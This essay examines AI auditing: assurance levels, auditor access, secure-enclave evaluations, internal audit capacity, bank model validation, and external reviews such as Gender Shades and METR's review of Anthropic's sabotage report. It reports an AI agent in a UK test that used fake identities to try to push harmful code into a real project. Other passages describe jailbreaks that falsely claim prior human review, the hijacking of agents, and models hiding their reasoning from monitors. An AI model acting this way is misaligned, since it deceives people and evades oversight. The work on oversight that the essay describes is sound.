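| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Outputs of several model versions, switchable safety filters, written statements from the company, an organisation chart | The auditor's own private tests, brief attack testing, interviews with key staff about governance | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
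| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least; $1 million or more | Some internals, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, safety documents, past incidents, staff from several departments | Rerunning some of the company's tests, extensive attack testing, looking for deliberate underperformance, matching the audited model to the deployed one | Early to mid-2026, given investment in methods and in protecting secrets |
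| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | All internals and training data, detailed computing records, internal messages about safety, the right to examine any process or decision | Continuous automated monitoring, review of major decisions as managers make them | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, physical sites, full access for several independent teams | Unannounced inspections, tests of the hardware itself, rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

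At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. They can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. They will probably miss abilities that only skilled testers can draw out, and they cannot detect models the company hasn't disclosed. A typical conclusion is that the auditor found no evidence the system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. Accountants phrase limited assurance in the same negative way. Brundage and colleagues concede that this work would not be called an audit in some other fields.

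An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathered itself. It can catch careless safety work, basic security failures and a company that reports only its best test results. For Wexcombe, it might report that it reproduced the biological tests and that the company followed its own release rule. But it still assumes that the areas it sampled are typical and that Wexcombe isn't actively deceiving it.

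At AAL-3, auditors should be able to detect most concealment, including undisclosed large training runs, if records of computing use are good enough. They must assume that their monitoring tools work and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues accept that a thoroughly sceptical outsider still would not rely on the result when the stakes are very high.

AAL-4 is meant to satisfy that sceptic. It borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties and could be used to check whether the United States and China are keeping to an agreement on AI safety. It does not rule out cheating by methods that even well-funded experts have not imagined, or through unknown flaws in long-studied cryptography. Cheating through such flaws seems more likely than it did in January, though newer cryptographic methods may prevent it.

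The scheme combines duration, access, method and the auditor's independence in a single grade, which makes some audits hard to grade. A two-week inspection with full access to the weights, for example, would involve more access than AAL-2 but less time than AAL-1. It would help if auditors also reported each of the four separately.

### Whether anyone has reached AAL-2

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. The period in which they expected AAL-2 to become practical has passed, but it is unclear whether anyone has completed an audit at that level.

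Some of the access auditors need already exists. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes daily contact with American and British government testers during critical phases. The company gave government researchers models at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). This access went well beyond testing outputs, but it focused on safeguards. An AAL-2 auditor would also examine how the company makes decisions and interview staff in several departments.

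*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could apparently meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a three-week AAL-1 audit.

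### Why companies withhold access

Developers have good reasons to limit what auditors see. Their weights, training data and internal tools are very valuable to competitors, and an auditor who works for several developers may carry knowledge from one to another. Detailed documents about safeguards could help someone defeat them. Privacy rules restrict access to some datasets, and export controls may limit what foreign nationals can see. A written finding could also become evidence in a lawsuit.

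Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. If a developer sees the questions, they may end up in the training data of its next model, which would then score well without being any safer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), guidance published that August by an industry body of frontier developers, ties access to the purpose of the work:

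- Assessors who repeat a developer's tests may need a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules.
- Assessors who bring their own methods need more hands-on use, and perhaps a version with limited safety training.
- Assessors who attack the safeguards need a model with representative safeguards in place.

In all cases, the Forum wants developers to provide "only the minimum information necessary" and to protect training data and weights. Assessors must show they can handle sensitive material before receiving it.

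Matching access to purpose is sensible, but the minimum-information rule works poorly for an audit of a whole company. If Wexcombe decides what is necessary, it has little reason to mention the internal coding agent. The rule probably does little harm in a narrow test, and the Forum says its guidance does not cover auditing more broadly. The Forum also acknowledges that documents describe how a developer intended a system to work, so reviewers who see only documents learn little about how it performs under stress.

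### On-site review and standard contracts

The simplest way to protect confidential information is to have auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices that the company issues. Companies planning a merger already use "clean teams", whose members see confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having each auditor examine a different part of the company, which limits how much any one of them could leak. But unless a lead auditor sees all the findings, nobody may notice when parts that are safe separately are unsafe together.

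Contracts can set out what developers and assessors may each do. At present, the two sides mostly negotiate new confidential terms for each job, although OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for pre-release testing. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for an auditor who asks to see less.

Brundage and colleagues argue that an access agreement should specify rights, obligations and permitted uses of what the auditor sees. They cite the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which they call the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. The Forum recommends a baseline for drafting access agreements, and AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest.

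A recommended contract cannot force a developer to open its files. For such cases, Brundage and colleagues borrow a rule from financial auditing, under which an auditor treats an unjustified refusal as a reason to doubt the company's claim. If Wexcombe refused to show its testing logs, the auditor would say so in its report and would not give the claim a clean result.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look inside. It lets an evaluator test a model without seeing the weights, and without showing the developer the questions. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure that works roughly as follows:

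1. One party starts the enclave on a cloud computer. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key.
2. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software in the enclave. Both parties compare it with the fingerprint of the software they agreed to run.
3. If the fingerprints match, the developer sends in its model and the evaluator sends in its questions, each over an encrypted connection.
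4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the results that both parties approved.
5. The enclave shuts down and the chip destroys the key.

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the partners used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins for their real secrets. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. The transfer and computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so most of the time went on getting people to agree.

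The pilot showed that two organisations could work through the procedure together. OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot did not protect anything confidential.

A test with real secrets followed in 2026. On 27 August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested a private Google model in an enclave: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight model from the previous year. AVERI used unpublished safety questions from MLCommons, a benchmarking group, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google could not see the questions or the answers, and the evaluators could not see the weights.

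This is a real advance, though the accounts of it come from the organisations that built and ran the system. The protection depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding, and on the software having no serious flaw. In this case Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so the evaluators relied on the chip makers not to help Google.

An enclave by itself also does little to deepen an auditor's access. The evaluators still learned only how the model answered their questions, which is close to outputs-only access. An auditor would also need to check that the model in the enclave is the one customers use, and would have to look elsewhere for Wexcombe's training logs or release decisions.

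### Whether deep access is worth the risk

Even with these protections, deep access might create more danger than the added assurance justifies. Every outsider with access to a model's internals adds a possible route for theft, and a developer cannot recall leaked weights. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because leaked accounts mainly hurt the company, while a leaked model could hurt people who had no say in the audit.

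Events in 2026 have made the objection harder to dismiss. The UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project by using fake identities to win the maintainer's approval. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic said that failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed, and it paused some outside cyber evaluations. It then declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, and Ticong found no public explanation for treating the two models differently.

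The institute had switched off the developer's cyber safeguards and given the agents internet access. Auditors at AAL-2 also need to remove safeguards, so the incident is directly relevant to what Brundage and colleagues recommend. Internet access is easier to give up, because an evaluator can test hacking skills against simulated targets on a closed network, though somewhat less realistically. No weights were stolen in the incident, and it is a better argument for strict containment than for limiting auditors to a model's public outputs.

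Keeping auditors out also carries a security risk. An auditor confined to the public product won't find out if Wexcombe guards its weights badly. If deep access added a 1 in 1,000 chance of theft, but the audit led Wexcombe to fix a weakness that carried a 1 in 100 chance, the audit would make theft less likely overall. The real figures are unknown and will vary with the company's security and the auditor's.

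The objection is strongest against letting copies of the weights leave the developer, which few audit questions require. It is much weaker against access to logs, incident reports and interviews. An auditor can study these on company premises, and they provide much of what separates AAL-2 from AAL-1.

Testing models without safeguards is the difficult case. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, expects rising security requirements to make outside access harder and calls for better technical infrastructure. On 1 October 2026, UK AISI announced changes to the security of its frontier evaluations and said that work remained. Until evaluators can show that their test environments securely contain these models, developers can fairly insist that this part of an audit happen on their own premises.

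## Why companies struggle to audit their own AI

A company's own auditors can often get logs, internal messages and interviews by asking, while outside auditors have to negotiate for them. But in a survey of 213 people in internal audit, most of them senior, only 28% were confident that their teams could audit AI risks effectively (Chambers, *Focus on the Future*, 2026).

That figure is rough. The research firm Panterra ran the survey in 2025 for Optro, an audit-software company then known as AuditBoard. The respondents were volunteers from Optro's own customer panel, so a margin of error can't be calculated; for a random sample of the same size, 213, it would be about six percentage points. Companies that buy audit software may also have better-funded audit teams than most, so the true share could be lower. On the other hand, Optro gains from a worrying result, and the report ends by inviting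 readers to book a demonstration.

### Finding the systems

An audit team can't plan its work without a list of the AI systems in use, and a complete list is hard to compile because AI often enters a company without anyone buying it as AI. Everyone at Larkfield knows about the chat agent. But if the supplier of its personnel software added a feature that ranks job applicants, or someone in collections pasted borrowers' letters into a free chatbot, the purchasing records wouldn't show it.

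ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in those and related jobs. Nine in ten said employees at their organisation use AI. The share of organisations with a formal AI policy rose from 28% to 38% in a year, but 25% still had no active policy. If no policy requires staff to declare the AI tools they use, an auditor has to look for those tools in expense claims and network records.

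Companies may also know that a supplier uses AI without having examined it. In an AuditBoard survey of over 400 risk, compliance and audit professionals in North America and Europe, 92% were confident that they could see where their suppliers and other third parties used AI, but only two-thirds of organisations formally assessed the risks of that AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least a quarter were confident that they could see where third parties used AI even though their organisation had not formally assessed its risks.

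### Limits to audit against

A company's risk appetite is the amount of risk its board is willing to accept. If the board hasn't set one, an auditor can report that a chat agent misquotes one balance in 200, but can't say whether that is too many. The auditor shouldn't set the limit, because they would later be auditing their own decision. Larkfield has a 1% limit for its chat agent only because of a promise it made to its bank, and nobody has made a promise about the feature that ranks job applicants.

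In Chambers's survey, 63% of organisations had not defined a formal risk appetite or governance framework for AI. This figure probably overstates the problem, because a company may already have general limits that apply to AI. If Larkfield caps the share of customers who receive wrong figures from any source, the cap covers the agent too.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, takes a similar view. In November, it told its examiners that banks need not define a separate risk appetite for AI and should instead manage what AI adds to the risks they already track (OCC, 2026). A board may still set a separate one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Either way, the limit has to be specific enough to test, and "low tolerance for customer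 harm" is too vague for that.

### Bought-in models and missing records

Larkfield's internal auditors can test the chat agent as often as they like, but they can't find out what data the developer trained the model on. According to the consultancy iason's summary of current US guidance, banks remain accountable for validating and monitoring suppliers' models even though they can see little of how those models work. A large bank may be able to insist on documents before it signs a contract, but a small lender usually has to accept the developer's standard terms.

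Boards seem to give AI risks little attention. In a survey of 525 professionals at large and mid-sized American companies, only 36% said their boards regularly discuss the risks of third-party AI. Schellman (2026), a firm that audits and certifies companies' AI programmes, commissioned the survey.

Companies often have poor records of their own systems too. An internal auditor can sometimes fill a gap by asking the engineer who built the system, but not after that engineer has left. Staff turnover had left such gaps at both organisations that Kim and colleagues studied. An engineer's memory is also weak evidence, because another auditor can't recheck it. Larkfield's logs from before April don't record which version of the instructions the agent was using, and its engineers can't change that.

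### Yearly plans and monthly changes

Internal audit departments commonly follow a plan that the board approves once a year. Chambers argues that fixed annual plans can no longer keep up, and 41% of the survey's respondents had revised theirs mid-year because of outside shocks. If Larkfield changes its agent's instructions every month and its auditors test the agent once a year, eleven of the twelve versions go untested.

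Other staff who oversee AI have the same difficulty. CPA Practice Advisor's *Enterprises Are Deploying AI Faster Than They Can Govern It* (2026) describes a study for Smarsh, which sells communications-data services. The study found that 55% of enterprises were deploying AI, but only 26% said their governance fully kept pace.

Holding some audit days in reserve for significant system changes would help, but it requires spare staff, which many departments don't have. In Chambers's survey, 43% had the same budget as the year before, 18% had a smaller one, and 57% had not changed their staffing. The Internal Audit Foundation's *Internal Audit Is Being Asked to Do More With Less* (2026), from the research arm of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), also describes limited budgets and staff across North America. Optro sponsored both surveys, so they are not fully independent of each other.

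### Two kinds of expertise, and what they cost

Auditors know how to draw a sample, trace a claim to a record and write a finding that holds up when managers dispute it. Machine-learning engineers know how a model can pass a test for the wrong reasons.

Suppose a lender builds a model to predict which borrowers will default. An auditor with no engineering training might confirm that staff ran the required test and signed the form, but miss that some borrowers in the test data were also in the training data, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. An engineer would probably notice the overlap but, without audit training, might change the pass mark after seeing the results or keep too few notes for anyone to repeat the work. Few people are good at both engineering and auditing, so a company usually needs at least two specialists.

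Two specialists are expensive for a company with little for them to audit. Suppose each costs $200,000 a year and works 220 days, and a thorough audit takes one person 30 days. If Larkfield has three AI systems and audits each once a year, the work fills 90 of the pair's 440 days, and each audit costs about $133,000. A company with enough systems to keep both busy gets 14 audits for the same money, at about $29,000 each. A bank with 400 models would need about 55 specialists, some of whom could concentrate on a single type of model.

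Most audit departments are closer to Larkfield's position than to the bank's. In Chambers's survey, 36% of organisations had six or fewer full-time auditors to cover everything from payroll to cybersecurity. Two AI specialists would take up a third of a six-person team. Smaller companies therefore tend to train an existing auditor part-time, borrow an engineer from another department or hire outside help.

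### How banks check their models

Large banks have long had enough models to justify teams of specialist validators, who check the models that colleagues build to score loans, detect fraud and estimate losses. In April 2011, two American supervisors, the OCC and the Federal Reserve, gave this work a common framework by issuing joint guidance on managing model risk.

A validator checks whether a model's theory and data suit its purpose, compares its predictions with what happened, and monitors its performance for decline after launch. If a credit model predicts that about 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default and 320 do, the validator has to find out whether the economy has worsened or the model is faulty.

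The validator also needs enough authority to make the model's builders respond. The consultancy Ankura describes this "effective challenge" as the job of objective experts with the independence and standing to influence outcomes. Internal auditors then examine whether the whole arrangement works, and iason notes that they should not repeat the validators' tests. Because one team can specialise in models and the other in controls, companies don't need to find people with both skills, who are scarce.

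On 17 April 2026, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced new guidance, issued jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, to replace the 2011 text. The new guidance is likely to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and departing from it "will not result in supervisory criticism" on its own. It covers a bank's credit-scoring model but excludes generative AI and AI agents, such as Larkfield's chat agent, because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing.

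The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November with a framework for examiners, though it is not binding on banks either. It covers generative AI and agents under the name "Super Intelligence", a term taken from an executive order. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the depth, frequency and independence of validation may vary with how fast a system changes and how much it relies on outside models. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, had reported in the summer that examiners were already asking about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches in routine examinations.

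In the November framework, the OCC suggests ranking AI systems by the harm a failure could do rather than by how advanced they are, which would help any company compiling a list of its AI. A simple rules-based agent that can make payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal memos. The April guidance's definition of a model excludes software that follows fixed rules, so a company that used it for its inventory could leave out the payment agent.

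Banks' experience with validating models carries over only partly to generative AI. A prediction that a borrower will default eventually proves right or wrong, but a chatbot's answer can be accurate but also incomplete and misleading, so validators have to build new tests and decide how to score them. It is easier to transfer established practices such as keeping an inventory of models, separating reviewers from builders and recording who approved what.

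Small banks face much the same economics as Larkfield, and the OCC says the new guidance generally excludes their models. Banks that still want validation can hire outside validators. ProSight, a financial-industry association, considers outside or shared validation defensible if the validators have the expertise and authority to challenge a model's owners, and it runs a Model Validation Consortium. On the figures above, five lenders of Larkfield's size could together provide enough work for two full-time specialists.

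### What readiness surveys measure

Surveys differ widely on how many companies believe they could pass an AI audit. In Schellman's survey, 74% of respondents believed their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit today. Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit* reports that 78% of executives in a 2026 survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of AI governance within 90 days. The wording probably explains part of the difference, since an executive who was fairly but not strongly confident could count as ready in the first survey and unready in the second.

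Schellman headlined its press release with the claim that 74% of enterprises say they are ready and "only 27% actually are". The survey doesn't support this, because the 27% are respondents who described their own governance programmes as fully mature, and nobody audited any of the companies. A company can also pass an audit with a programme it considers unfinished.

Other answers in the same survey are better evidence of overconfidence. Only 57% of organisations had a formal AI governance policy, and 44% had procedures for AI incidents. If everyone answered the questions about having a policy and passing an audit, at least 17% of respondents thought their organisation could pass even though it had no formal policy. ISO/IEC 42001 requires one, though some respondents may have had a less demanding audit in mind.

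Internal Audit Foundation's *New Survey from The IIA and AuditBoard Report Reveals Growing Awareness* (2026) found that only four in ten audit leaders thought their departments were adequately prepared for AI-enabled fraud. In this kind of fraud, criminals use AI against a company, for example to forge financial documents. The figure, the IIA's most recent on AI, does not measure whether auditors can examine the company's own AI.

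All of these surveys come from organisations that sell something to worried companies. For example, ISACA sponsored ITPro's article *Audit and security professionals must step up to govern AI*, which promotes ISACA's AI credentials for auditors.

| Survey | Who answered | Main question | Sponsor's business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chambers | 213 internal audit staff, from Optro's customers | Confidence in auditing AI risks | Audit software |
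| AuditBoard | Over 400 risk, compliance and audit professionals | Oversight of third-party AI | Audit software |
| ISACA | Over 3,400 audit, security and technology professionals | AI use and policies | Training and credentials |
| Internal Audit Foundation | 373 senior internal audit leaders | Readiness for AI-enabled fraud | Training and credentials (IIA); audit software (AuditBoard) |
| Schellman | 525 US professionals who work with AI or its governance | Ability to pass an AI compliance audit | AI audits and certification |
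| Grant Thornton, in Global Legal Post | US business executives | Confidence in passing an audit within 90 days | Accounting, audit and advice |
| Smarsh, in CPA Practice Advisor | Enterprises | Whether governance matches the pace of AI | Communications-data services |

A commercial interest doesn't make a result false, and the surveys agree that policies and controls lag behind the use of AI. But the surveys record opinions, which are much weaker evidence than audit results, and companies rarely publish those results.

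### An early method for internal audits

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes a practical method for a company's internal teams to audit an AI system while the company is still building it. The researchers, from Google and the non-profit Partnership on AI, borrowed from aerospace, medical devices and finance, where engineers document a product's risks before anyone relies on it.

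The method has five stages. In scoping, the auditors review the system's intended use and who it might harm. In mapping, they identify the people involved and interview them about how the system is being built. They then collect documents, including "datasheets" that describe the training data and "model cards" that describe what a model is for and how well it performs. In testing, they try to make the system fail and rate how likely and how serious each failure would be. In reflection, the last stage, the auditors and the product team compare the results with the company's stated principles and agree on repairs or on abandoning the product.

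Much of the method is now familiar. Model cards, which slightly predate it, are now a common way to document a model, and AI testing routinely includes deliberate attempts to make a system fail. The chart of responsibilities in Kim and colleagues' prototype serves a similar purpose to the mapping stage. Companies seem to have been slower to start the process early. Scoping might have stopped the unwanted document-tagging tool that Kim and colleagues examined.

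Raji and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit. Better methods do little to change that.

### Skill and independence

Most of the obstacles so far are problems of skill, information or money, which a company can reduce by spending more, but independence is a separate problem. Suppose Larkfield hired an excellent machine-learning engineer as an internal auditor, and the engineer found the fake note that tricks the agent into granting payment plans. Larkfield would still set the engineer's salary and decide whether the bank heard about the finding. Reporting to the board protects the engineer from pressure by the chat agent's managers, but not from pressure by a board that wants good news.

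Frontier developers employ many of the world's best machine-learning researchers, so surveys of ordinary audit departments are a poor guide to their abilities. An internal audit team at such a company could probably get the expertise it needs from colleagues. It would have a harder time convincing outsiders that it reported everything it found, especially if a finding would delay a major release.

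Some accounts of the new bank guidance blur the distinction. *SR 26-2 Model Risk Management*, by the credit-data company Credit Benchmark, interprets the guidance as judging independence by the rigour of a review rather than by the organisation chart. This is reasonable for a bank's own purposes, since a separate team that approves everything is no use to it. It helps outsiders less, because they can see an organisation chart more easily than they can judge a confidential review.

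### What internal teams do better

The greatest advantage of internal teams is that they can examine a system before launch, when it is easy to change. If an internal tester had tried the fake note a month before Larkfield released its agent, the company could have rewritten the instructions in an afternoon. The outside auditor found the weakness after the release, when borrowers could already have exploited it.

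Insiders also know which meeting really decides on a release, which log is unreliable and which team has stopped following the policy. They can return every month without a new contract, and showing them confidential material adds less risk of a leak than showing it to outsiders. Their work also makes an outside audit cheaper because the inventory, version numbers and approvals are already in order.

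Internal staff can also get a product changed through managers who answer to the same board. But an auditor who helps redesign a system can no longer judge it impartially. A large bank can assign someone else to the next review. If Larkfield had two AI auditors and one helped write version 13 of the agent's instructions, only the other could audit that version.

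## What outside reviewers add

An internal auditor can find a fault early and get it repaired, but people outside the company can't tell whether the auditor reported everything. The case for external review starts from this problem and usually has four premises:

- Developers have an interest in favourable results.
- Outsiders bring expertise and perspectives that a developer may lack.
- Some of the evidence is properly confidential, so the public needs someone it trusts to read it.
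- Reviewers who see several companies can carry lessons between them.

Brundage and colleagues make a large part of this argument for frontier developers. Gueorguieva, Bogen and O'Shaughnessy (2026), in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, give the first two premises as reasons for outside assessment of AI in general. Documented cases support the first three premises reasonably well, but there is little evidence for the fourth.

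### A developer's figures and a hospital's

Brundage and colleagues note that companies "grading their own homework" have a mixed record in other industries. A developer's stake in the results can affect its figures even when the developer is honest, as happened with a model that predicts sepsis.

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and doctors need to treat it quickly. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

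Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system and measured an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%), even though it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. Doctors had not given antibiotics in time in only 183 of the cases it caught, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged stays to find each patient whose treatment the model might have sped up.

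Much of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. It identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Scoring a model this way gives it credit for "predicting" sepsis that doctors already suspect. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used an imprecise definition that was not clinically meaningful, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The figure could mislead a hospital without anyone at Epic falsifying anything, because the definition made the product look better.

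The Michigan researchers worked for a health system that used the model, so ISO/IEC would call their test a second-party check. A single outside test can also mislead. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the same model produced AUCs from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83 (the top of Epic's own range). A hospital in another city would have learned little about its own patients from any one of these tests.

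Epic released a rebuilt model in 2022. Hospitals can tune it on their own patients' data, and Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it at four health systems for *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026).

| | First model | Rebuilt model |
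|---|---|---|
| Period tested | 2018–2019 | 2023–2025 |
| Sample | 38,455 hospital stays at one health system | 227,091 patient encounters at four |
| Epic's own AUC | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| AUC measured outside Epic | 0.63 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of sepsis cases caught | 33% | 60%, fixed by the researchers for comparison |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% | 13–26% |

The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the columns are only roughly comparable. But Wong and colleagues ran the old model on the new patients, and the rebuilt model did better at every site. Epic's figures now agree fairly well with the outside ones. The new design addressed the researchers' complaints, so their criticism probably contributed to it, though the study does not cover Epic's reasons for the redesign.

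The benefit to patients is less clear. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Most of the rebuilt model's alerts are still false alarms, and Wong and colleagues did not measure whether it reduces deaths.

### Groups the developers had overlooked

The best-known evidence for the second premise is also several years old. Gender Shades, published by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in 2018, audited commercial software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. The software guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Some common collections of test photographs were more than three-quarters male, and in some only about 5% of the faces had darker skin, so software could score well on them while failing badly on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from photographs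 of members of parliament and compared error rates for each combination of gender and skin type.

They sent their results to the companies in December 2017 in a paper that did not name the companies, then named them publicly two months later. All three released new versions within about seven months of the audit. Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

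| Company | In the first audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between best- and worst-served groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | Fell from 20.8 to 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | Fell from 33.7 to 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | Fell from 34.4 to 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | No earlier figure |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | No earlier figure |

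Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%. The contrast suggests that being named made companies fix the problem, and that their competitors did not learn from this on their own. It can't prove this, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too, from a worse start. Five companies are also a small sample, and the test measured only errors on one set of photographs, not what happened to people when customers used the software on them.

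A 2019 study by NIST, the US standards agency, found similar concerns with facial recognition more broadly. The Gender Shades paper has since received more than 3,400 citations, according to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, a retrospective by AJL, Buolamwini's own organisation. The 2018 error rates are no guide to products on sale today, but the audit is still a good example of outsiders asking a question that the developers had not asked, or at least not answered in public.

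### Government testers at OpenAI and Anthropic

Facial software is fairly easy to test from outside, but outsiders may know too little about frontier models to find much. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supporting outside verification concedes that most expertise in frontier safety is inside the companies. Published accounts of government testing suggest that skilled outsiders can still find serious flaws if they get enough access and time.

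OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American institute, CAISI, tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer and visit websites for its user. In July 2025, the testers found two new security flaws that at first looked useless because other protections blocked them. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent. This attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computers that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but found these flaws in the released version, so testing before release had not been enough.

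The British institute, UK AISI, spent several months from May 2025 attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, including general-purpose ways to get past the safeguards and settings that let harmful content avoid moderation. OpenAI changed the product's configuration, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of the filters. UK AISI judged that the full system had become substantially stronger.

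Testers from both institutes attacked the filters that protect Anthropic's Claude models. They found that falsely stating that a human had already reviewed something could get harmful content past the filter, much like the fake note that fooled Larkfield's agent. Anthropic patched this weakness. Another attack disguised harmful exchanges so well that the company restructured its safeguards instead of blocking that one method.

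These cases support the premise about expertise, since the CAISI attack needed people who understood both conventional hacking and AI agents, and OpenAI had already done its own security testing. But the number of weaknesses found probably overstates the danger that testing removed, because UK AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Real attackers would have had neither advantage, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures would have been much harder for them to find.

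Most of the detail also comes from the developers, which decide what to publish. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. This suggests capacity, but the public can't tell from the number alone how many serious flaws the evaluations found or how many the developers fixed.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

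A developer can't publish everything a sceptic would want to see. The third premise is that a trusted outsider can read the confidential material and tell everyone else whether it supports the developer's conclusions.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by the company's models was very low but "not fully negligible". Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as planting hidden flaws in code or tampering with the training data of its successors. Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit evaluator, to review the report's argument.

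METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic gave the reviewers: the unredacted report, an unredacted draft of an internal review, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind a past decision about the model's ability to act autonomously. METR also sent a checklist of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm, asked follow-up questions in writing and interviewed key employees. One question was whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence it relied on.

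METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. It objected mainly to the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks. Anthropic relied partly on reading the reasoning that the model writes out as it works. METR replied that a model might pursue a bad goal almost by instinct, without writing anything incriminating, and that Anthropic was perhaps too confident in its monitoring. METR considered this unlikely in a model of Opus 4's limited abilities, so the objection only slightly reduced its confidence in the conclusion, though it would matter more for a stronger model.

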